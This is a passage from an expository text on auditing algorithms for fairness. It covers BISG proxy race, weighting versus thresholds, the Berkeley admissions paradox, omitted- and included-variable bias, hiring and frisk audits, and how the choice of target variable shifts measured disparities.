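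*Envisage* (2026), a paper on software that previews the results of cosmetic surgery, gives a more extreme example. Only 65 of its test cases had a Monk skin tone rating: two at tone 3, 35 at tone 5, 23 at tone 6, four at tone 7 and one at tone 8. A face-recognition score averaged 0.872 at tone 5, 0.879 at tone 6 and 0.793 at tone 7. The drop at tone 7 fits earlier findings about face recognition and darker skin, but that average comes from four people, which the researchers say is too few for a firm conclusion.

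Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to the common practice of comparing a disparity with a fixed limit, such as the American "four-fifths rule" for selection rates. A fixed limit raises false alarms for small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a test that adapts to the size of each group and uses Bayesian methods for the smallest. The test also identifies a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for a disparity of a given size to be detected. Reporting this zone lets an auditor avoid presenting a lack of evidence as a finding of equal treatment.

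### Race inferred from a surname and an address

Sometimes the auditor has no group labels at all. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, although they must show that they don't discriminate by it. Regulators have filled the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person with surname s, living in area g, belongs to racial group r:

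P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in the area. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are White and 40 per cent are Black. One in 10,000 of the country's White residents and four in 10,000 of its Black residents live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the neighbourhood gives a White-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6. Someone there with that surname is therefore about 73 per cent likely to be Black, compared with 40 per cent from the surname alone. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is false wherever relatives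 live near one another.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally that led to a $98 million payment, and critics in Congress called the method "junk science". For an audit, BISG has to measure the gap between groups accurately as well as assign most people to the right group.

### How labelling errors mix the groups

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when an auditor treats inferred race as true race, the average for people given a particular label is a mixture of the true groups' averages, weighted by how many members of each group received that label.

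Suppose group A pays 10 on average for insurance and group B pays 20. Of the people labelled A, 95 per cent really belong to A, and of those labelled B, 70 per cent really belong to B. If the mislabelled people are typical of their true groups, the measured averages are

labelled A: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5

labelled B: 0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 10 = 17

The measured gap is 6.5, although the true gap is 10. With two groups, the ratio of the measured gap to the true gap is always the sum of the two shares of correct labels minus 1, which here is 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65. If nine tenths of the population have the label A, 92.5 per cent of all labels are correct, yet the measured gap is more than a third smaller than the true gap.

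However, mislabelled people may not be typical of their group. BISG and insurance prices both depend on addresses. Members of A who live among members of B are more likely to be labelled B, and may also pay the higher prices charged there. The table compares two possibilities for a population of 1,000. In both, group A pays 10 on average and group B pays 20.

| Label | True group | People | Average price, mislabelled people typical | Average price, prices follow address |
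|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 855 | 10 | 9.65 |
| A | B | 45 | 20 | 12.2 |
| B | A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | B | 70 | 20 | 25 |
| **Measured gap** | | | **6.5** | **13.7** |

The labels are the same in both cases, but the measured gap is too small in one and too large in the other. Knowing how often the labels are wrong is therefore not enough to correct the result.

Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They assigned each of about 1.85 million voters in 100 postal areas the average car insurance premium for their age, sex and area. They then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and used the most probable label. About 81 per cent of the labels matched the voters' own answers. These are the gaps in monthly premium between White voters and each other group.

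| Group | Reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows the gaps that would result if mislabelled people were typical of their true groups. Such mislabelling would have reduced every gap, because White voters paid the least and many of them received other labels. With the actual premiums, the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters shrank, but the gap for Black voters grew by 29 per cent. The researchers trace this to labelling errors that vary with an area's racial make-up and are related to its premiums. After they controlled for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still 31 per cent larger with inferred race (2.27 compared with 1.74), while the gap for Asian voters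 was 1.18 either way.

These premiums are averages for an area, so voters of the same age and sex in the same area are always assigned the same premium. This ties prices to addresses more closely than individual insurance quotes would, and may exaggerate the second kind of error. The researchers also prove that mislabelling must reduce the variation between groups if errors between any two groups are equally common in both directions. North Carolina doesn't meet this condition, because about 140,000 Black voters were labelled "White" and about 82,000 White voters were labelled "Black". The mixture formula doesn't need the condition, so it is more useful in practice.

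Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied the health records of more than five million American patients. Some patients' race was recorded only after a delay, so the researchers could check what an earlier audit would have found. Inferring the missing entries from names and addresses was fairly accurate for individuals, but it did not significantly reduce the errors in estimated disparities across all the health outcomes.

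### Thresholds, weights and ranges

An auditor who wants to avoid doubtful labels might keep only the people whose race the formula predicts with high confidence. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can make the measured disparity less accurate. In its first example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood finds a gap of 100 points.

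The alternative is to give nobody a single label. Each person counts towards every group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it:

estimated rate for group r = Σ P(person is in r) × decision / Σ P(person is in r)

where the decision is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and the estimated gap is the correct 40 points.

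This works because neighbours get the same decision regardless of race. In Chen and colleagues' second example, they don't:

| Neighbourhood | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Poor | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 |

Members of B do better than their neighbours from A, but most of B lives in the poor neighbourhood, so B's overall rate is 45 per cent compared with 55 per cent for A. The true gap is 10 points, but labelling by majority gives 46 and weighting gives about 18. Weighting overstates the gap when the disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours, and understates it when that group does worse.

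Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded race, inferring race from addresses alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting understated them, because in most areas White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 per cent. The applicants who still had labels lived in the most segregated areas, where race and income are especially hard to tell apart. A low threshold did better only because two errors partly cancelled out, which may not happen in other data.

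One advantage of weighting is that an auditor may know the direction of its error. If there is good reason to think Black applicants do worse than White applicants from the same area, the true gap is probably at least as large as the weighted one.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue that a single figure for the disparity is more precise than the data justify. An auditor typically has one dataset with addresses and decisions and another with addresses and race, but nothing that links race to the decisions about particular people. In the second lending example, the auditor knows that the rich neighbourhood has 70 members of A, 30 of B and 73 approvals. Since B has only 30 members there, between 43 and 70 of those approvals went to members of A. In the poor neighbourhood, A may have received anywhere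 from none to all of the 27 approvals.

The overall gap could therefore be anything from 14 points in favour of B to 94 points in favour of A. In the first example, where everyone in a neighbourhood got the same decision, the range shrinks to a single figure of 40 points. Better proxies also narrow the range, as do extra assumptions, such as a limit on how much the treatment of neighbours can differ. Kallus and colleagues prove that the data give only a range unless unrealistically strong conditions hold. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, we can tell the direction of the disparity, apart from sampling error, without guessing who received which decision.

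### Probabilities in a production system

Some companies already use weighted estimates routinely. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn checks its rankings and recommendations for racial disparities. About 6 per cent of the site's American members have stated their race, so the system combines their answers with BISG probabilities for everyone else, without assigning any member a single racial label. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the data on how well the ranking worked. The teams exchange only encrypted records and see only group totals.

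The company reported low bias in both systems it tested. In one test, on a system that ranks members, the team checked whether people from one group ranked just above or below people from another when their relevance didn't justify it. Six racial groups would have produced many pairings, some with little data, so the team merged them into two. Black, Hispanic and Native American members formed one group, and everyone else formed the other. Merging the groups made the test more sensitive to a difference between these two, but the test could no longer detect a difference between Black and Hispanic members, or between Asian and White members.

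The other test, on a recommendation system, kept all six groups and found that their confidence intervals overlapped. This does not establish equal treatment, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Weighting can also hide part of a real gap if members of one group get worse recommendations than other people with the same surname and area. Every group's score was below 80 per cent of the score for all the system's users. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the test covered only part of the United States, since BISG doesn't work for members abroad and some states' privacy laws exclude their residents.

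## Does a disparity survive a change in which characteristics are used or held constant?

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. That gap disappears when an auditor compares men and women who applied to the same department. Both comparisons use the same applicants, groups and decisions, and differ only in whether they hold department constant. Someone also has to choose which features a classifier may use, and that choice can change the decisions as well as the measured disparity.

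### Berkeley, department by department

DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a page of teaching notes, reports that 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues published an analysis in *Science* in 1975. The six largest departments received over a third of the applications. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives these figures for those six departments.

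| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| Total | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and men were ahead by 3 points in C and 4 in E. Men's overall lead of 15 points arises from where people applied. Departments A and B each admitted more than 60 per cent of applicants of each sex, and 51 per cent of the men applied to one of them, compared with 7 per cent of the women.

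An analyst can hold department constant by applying each sex's admission rates in each department to the same mix of departments. Using the mix of all 4,526 applicants, the University of Pennsylvania notes give adjusted admission rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women, which suggests that any bias ran against the men. But other mixes are just as legitimate and give different results.

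| Mix of departments | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Each sex's own | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| All applicants' | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| Men's, for both sexes | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| Women's, for both sexes | 30.3% | 30.3% |

Most of the women's advantage comes from department A, which makes up a large share of the men's applications and a small share of the women's. The figures don't control for qualifications. If the 108 women who applied to A were much better prepared than the men who did, the women's admission rate of 82 per cent could still have been too low.

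An auditor should hold department constant when testing whether admissions committees favoured men, because a committee can't choose who applies to it. But the auditor has reason not to when testing whether the university served women as well as men, because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant, and the university influences how many places each department has.

### Controlling for too little or too much

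If the question is about the committees, leaving out department produces omitted-variable bias, because the comparison is missing a relevant characteristic that differs between the groups. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of loan officers who consider applicants' payment history. If payment history is correlated with race but missing from the auditor's data, the officers can appear to discriminate when they don't.

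The opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias, is to hold constant a characteristic that should not affect the decision. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which sharply reduced the number of Black employees it would consider. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found the requirement unlawful because a diploma had little to do with job performance.

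Suppose that 60 of 100 white employees and 20 of 100 Black employees have a diploma, and that a company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else. It therefore promotes 30 per cent of the white employees and 10 per cent of the Black employees. An auditor who holds diploma status constant finds no disparity, even though the diploma requirement causes the entire gap.

Controlling for everything on record is therefore not a safe default. Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for the risk or qualification that the decision is supposed to depend on. They tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44 per cent of white pedestrians, 57 per cent of Black pedestrians and 58 per cent of Hispanic pedestrians.

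From everything officers had recorded before the frisk, including race, the researchers estimated the probability μ that a frisk would find a weapon. They then fitted the model

log odds of a frisk = θ_c + g(μ)

where g is a flexible function of risk and θ_c is a constant for group c, set to zero for white pedestrians. The number e raised to the power θ_c is the group's odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians with the same risk. These are the relative odds under different controls.

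| Held constant | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Nearly everything recorded | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for nearly everything shrinks the disparity in frisking because it adjusts for reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but are a poor guide to who has a weapon. Controlling for risk alone makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures. Of the pedestrians whom officers stopped, an estimated 2.7 per cent of white people, 1.5 per cent of Black people and 1.7 per cent of Hispanic people carried a weapon, so risk would justify frisking white pedestrians more often.

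The two kinds of control measure different things. Jung and colleagues simulated frisks whose probability depended on everything except race. Controlling for all the recorded characteristics correctly showed that race itself played no part. But at equal risk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of a frisk, because the simulated officers, like Duke Power, relied on characteristics that had little to do with the purpose of the decision.

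The method requires a purpose that can be stated and measured, and here it assumes that the right purpose of a frisk is to find weapons. It also has to estimate risk from the people officers did frisk. The disparities remained when the researchers allowed for officers also responding to some unrecorded sign that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but the order was reversed among high-risk pedestrians. A single overall figure can hide this reversal, because the comparison between the two groups depends on the mix of risks, as the Berkeley comparison depends on the mix of departments.

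### Equal totals in Barcelona

Analysts at Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's public employment agency, search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates within job types were less equal.

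| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell rightly concludes that an audit of the totals alone would miss these disparities. But the contrast arises partly because the near-equal totals are for hiring, while the gaps are in shortlisting. Women were already behind in shortlisting overall, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, and dividing the vacancies by type showed that this gap was concentrated in full-time and better-paid jobs. The salary bands seem to leave out many records, since men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89 per cent, higher than their rate in any of the three bands.

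Holding salary constant can also hide a disparity. The vacancies the system matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those it matched to men, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. A comparison within salary bands leaves out this difference, much as a comparison among diploma holders leaves out the effect of the diploma rule.

Education poses a similar problem. The agency shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications about 40 per cent less often than high-school graduates, and most candidates in several of the higher categories were women. The auditor should hold education constant if employers have good reason to avoid overqualified people, but otherwise doing so would hide part of the disadvantage to women.

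Omitted-variable bias is also possible, because the data don't include skills or work experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, since analysts do the matching. But analysts work from candidates' profiles, which may reflect the kind of work people have done or want to do. The gender field is also blank in 24 per cent of records.

### Removing the protected attribute

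A designer may try to prevent a disparity by withholding sex or race from the classifier. Other features can still act as proxies, as with the websites that together predict a visitor's sex. It can even be unclear what it means for a classifier to use the attribute. In the German credit data that Sonna and Grastien studied, no one who borrowed to buy a car was a single woman. A rule that approves all single people who borrow for a car therefore makes the same decision about everyone in the data as a rule that approves all single men who do so, although only the rule for men mentions sex.

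Sonna and Grastien prove that such pairs of rules exist whenever known facts about a population make one feature a proxy for the protected attribute. Checking whether a rule mentions sex is therefore a poor test of how it treats the people it has been applied to so far. The mention may still matter for new applicants, because the two rules would give different decisions for the first single woman to apply for a car loan.

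Equally accurate models can also produce different disparities when they use different features. Suppose that each of two groups has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay a loan. A lender who selects for long employment approves 45 applicants who would repay and 15 who would not in group A, and 35 who would and 5 who would not in group B. A lender who selects for punctual rent payments approves 40 who would repay and 10 who would not in each group. Both lenders judge 80 per cent of applicants correctly in each group, but only selecting for employment produces a gap in approval rates, of 20 percentage points. Similarly, on real data, Höltgen and a colleague greatly reduced disparities by removing the protected attribute, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

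Equal approval rates don't guarantee that a model treats the groups alike, either. A model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the effects cancel out. Ferrara proposes detecting this with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. If a second classifier can predict people's sex from these contributions better than chance, the features contribute differently to predictions for women and men. This standard is strict because the contributions of a relevant test also differ when one group scores higher on it, so the result doesn't by itself show that anything is unjustified.

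### What coarse features do to a disadvantaged group

Removing other features can also harm a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove two results about decision-makers who rank people on a simplified description. They assume that applicants with identical features have the same true value f, whatever their group. They also assume that the advantaged group A outnumbers the disadvantaged group D by a larger factor at higher values:

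μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D) whenever f(x) > f(x′)

where μ(x, A) is the share of the population that belongs to A and has features x. A simple score sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's true average. At least one cell has to mix people of different value. A technical assumption rules out coincidences in which different sets of applicants have the same average.

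Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a college that stops reading application essays. With invented figures, there might be 100 applicants in each group.

| Test | Essay | True value | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 4 | 18 | 30 |
| Weak | Weak | 0 | 12 | 40 |

The college has 50 places and chooses at random among applicants who are tied. On average, four ways of ranking them give these results.

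| Ranking | Average value of those admitted | Places for group D |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 8.0 | 15 |
| Test and group membership | 8.3 | 0 |
| Test and essay | 10.0 | 10 |
| Test only, but members of D with a strong test and essay go first | 8.2 | 19 |

One of the theorems is that an incentive to discriminate arises whenever a score ignores group membership and lumps together people of different value. When the college reads both the test and the essay, knowing an applicant's group adds nothing. If it ignores essays, group membership becomes informative, because applicants with strong tests have an average value of 8.3 in A and 7.3 in D. A college that cares only about value would then rank A above D at the same test result and give D no places.

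The other theorem is that for every simple score, there is a more complex rule that does at least as well on average value and on D's share for any number of places, and better on both for some number. In the example, the college can do this by first admitting the ten members of D who have a strong test and a strong essay.

That improvement treats applicants with identical features differently by group, which may be unlawful. Bringing back the essay alone raises the average value but reduces D's places from 15 to 10. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out the same effect in their own example, so their result does not mean that adding features always helps the disadvantaged group.

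Some evidence suggests that employers respond to the incentive. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" rules, in which racial gaps in callbacks to job applicants grew after employers could no longer ask about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race once they lacked the record.

The assumption that group membership adds no information to the full set of features is a strong one. It fails if a test understates one group's ability, as in the example of the 50-point error. It can also fail when records are accurate. Jung and colleagues note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In such cases, a decision-maker who wants accuracy has a reason to use group membership even before anyone simplifies the description.

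### The same applicant, but of the other sex

Holding department constant at Berkeley amounts to asking how the university would have treated the same applicants if their sex alone had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this question is badly defined because some of the characteristics the auditor holds constant are part of what sex is as a social category.

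Their target is the causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws one for Berkeley with arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. He treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination. To isolate it, one can imagine sending everyone to the mathematics department and changing only the sex on their forms. One can also leave applicants in the departments they chose and again change only the sex on the form. The average effect of changing "male" to "female" is then

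Σ (women's admission rate − men's admission rate) × share of applicants choosing the department

summed over departments, if women and men who apply to the same department are otherwise alike. For the six departments, this is 7 percentage points in women's favour with the men's choices and zero with the women's.

These calculations assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the Resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, not separate causes or effects of it. An auditor who held them all constant would have trouble saying what effect of being Catholic was left to measure.

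On their account, the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. They support this by comparing sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes acts irrationally and perhaps wrongly, but this is a different kind of wrong from sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect which subjects people study or how others treat them. If they did, earlobes would become a category worth protecting. Acting on sex is therefore discriminatory because of the patterns that a causal diagram sets aside as indirect effects of sex. The same argument applies to race, and to the idea of the same person "but of another race".

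Causal modellers have answered similar objections. Pearl holds that an intervention can be well defined even if nobody could carry it out, and the philosopher Clark Glymour also defends treating race and sex as causes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty is about meaning. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that is no longer water.

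A more practical approach is to change only what the decision-maker sees. An auditor can submit the same file twice, once marked "male" and once "female", without settling what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such changes are possible for an individual but deny that the result isolates sex from its associations, because an admissions officer who sees "female" on an application to study mathematics reacts to what that combination means when most such applicants are men.

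If changing the sex label changes the decision, both sides can take this as evidence of unequal treatment. If the decision stays the same, someone who defines discrimination as the direct effect of sex would conclude that the decision-maker did not discriminate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not, because a rule that penalises career breaks, for example, passes this test however much it disadvantages women.

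Audits of software also depend on how a person's sex is separated from their other characteristics. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that resets protected characteristics and their close proxies to the favoured group's values, keeps "merit" features fixed, and flags any decision that changes. In a test on census data, Barach reset sex, race and age group, and kept education, weekly hours and type of employment fixed. Correcting the flagged decisions made selection rates more equal, but the lower rate was still less than four fifths of the higher one because the merit features also carried information about group membership. If women work fewer paid hours because they do more of the childcare, it is debatable whether weekly hours should be treated as merit or as a proxy for sex. Resetting weekly hours instead of keeping them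 fixed could change which decisions count as biased.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they think makes up sex or race and then argue about which uses of the category are wrong. They do not supply a list themselves, so an auditor has no number while that debate continues. A causal modeller could reply that a small change, such as moving one applicant to another department, leaves the meaning of sex much as it was. That reply is weaker for larger questions, such as how race would affect decisions if Black and white families had the same incomes and lived in the same neighbourhoods, because race might mean something quite different in such a society.

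## Does a disparity survive a change in what the classifier predicts?

Three models scored the same American patients from the same insurance records. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group under the model that predicted medical costs and 26.7 per cent under the one that predicted chronic illness. The target variable is in this sense part of the description of the patients, because it determines which differences between them affect the score. Similarly, when a classifier has to choose a label for a photograph, the list of available labels determines which differences between photographs affect the result.

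### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) trained these models for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They mainly studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

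The algorithm did not use race. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

Both results are possible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference.

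Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending on a White patient and $2,400 on a Black patient (these figures are invented). A model that predicts costs perfectly gives the same score, $12,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. If that score is the cut-off, a Black patient with four conditions, whose predicted cost is $9,600, does not qualify. Improving the cost predictions can't remove this disparity, because they are already perfect.

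A score R is calibrated for cost C, or for health H, if patients with the same score have the same average in both groups:

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

The commercial score roughly met the first condition and failed the second. When the same illness leads to less spending in one group than in another, a score generally can't meet both conditions.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so this error probably makes the gap in illness look too small. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

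### Changing only the outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own with the same features and training method, changing only the target variable. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
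|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but the others did nearly as well. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one over another, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

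The study's better-known figure, that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation rather than a new model. The researchers replaced White patients above the commercial algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' actual illnesses, which are unavailable to any model in advance, so 46.5 per cent is better as a measure of the gap in health than as a prediction of the effect of changing the target.

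The manufacturer had a reason to predict costs, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this but note that avoidable costs would be a better target even for an institution that cares about spending, because such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it used the same features to predict a combination of health and cost, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

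Doctors' discretion corrected much less of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Later studies have returned to this case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares the same three outcomes and reports that a method called AEquity can identify the least biased one from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data. A hospital could then check its target before building a full model, if it has recorded a better alternative. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors matters when the target is biased. An extra feature can then do harm. For example, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic may improve predictions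 of cost because people who live far away get less treatment, but including it would give them lower scores than equally ill people who live closer.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

An outcome can also be the right one to predict but be recorded with errors. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied which fairness criteria still work when past decision-makers wrongly recorded some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified.

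Suppose that 50 of a group's 100 loan applicants are good risks and 50 are bad. A cut-off accepts 40 of the good risks and 10 of the bad ones. An earlier lender recorded a fifth of the good risks at every credit score as bad.

| | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

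The recording errors don't affect the selection rate, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. The true positive rate is also unchanged, because the good risks whom the lender recorded correctly are typical of all the good risks. The false positive rate is too high, because eight good risks above the cut-off are recorded as bad ones. A lender who uses these records to equalise false positive rates, or to satisfy equalized odds, will therefore tend to be too strict with this group.

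Liao and Naghizadeh prove that demographic parity and equal true positive rates hold up under this kind of error, while equal false positive rates and equalized odds don't. The result for true positive rates assumes the errors are equally common at every score. If the earlier lender mostly misjudged good risks with low scores, the true positive rate calculated from its records would be too high. Other kinds of error leave different criteria intact, so an auditor has to know which kind the records contain before choosing a criterion.

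### Where to draw the line in income

Many yes/no outcomes come from applying a threshold to a quantity. UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US census survey, has appeared in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness, and its task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) shows that this threshold is unusual. The median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

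A model that answered "no" for everyone would therefore be correct for roughly 76 per cent of all people, 88 per cent of Black people and 89 per cent of women. A standard model trained on the dataset was correct for 85 per cent of all people, 91.4 per cent of Black people and 92.7 per cent of women. Its accuracy is higher for the two disadvantaged groups largely because so few of their members earned that much.

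Moving the threshold changes the disparity even for a model that makes no mistakes. Suppose five people in group 1 earn 14, 27, 33, 55 and 70 thousand dollars, and five in group 2 earn 12, 16, 20, 28 and 60 thousand.

| Threshold | Group 1 above it | Group 2 above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| $25,000 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| $50,000 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

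Raising the threshold from $25,000 to $50,000 halves the difference between the two groups' rates, but group 2's rate is half of group 1's at both thresholds, so an auditor who reports ratios would see no change.

To test this on real data, Ding and colleagues traced the dataset back to its census source and recovered people's actual incomes. They then trained a new model for each of a series of income thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. Accuracy, the gap in selection rates and the gap in true positive rates all changed substantially with the threshold.

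They also tried three well-known corrections, one that alters the data before training, one that constrains training, and one that adjusts the decisions afterwards. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000, so researchers who test a correction only on the standard task may underestimate how much accuracy is usually lost by making a classifier fairer. With the correction applied during training, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold rose. High thresholds left too few high earners to compare the methods reliably on true positive rates.

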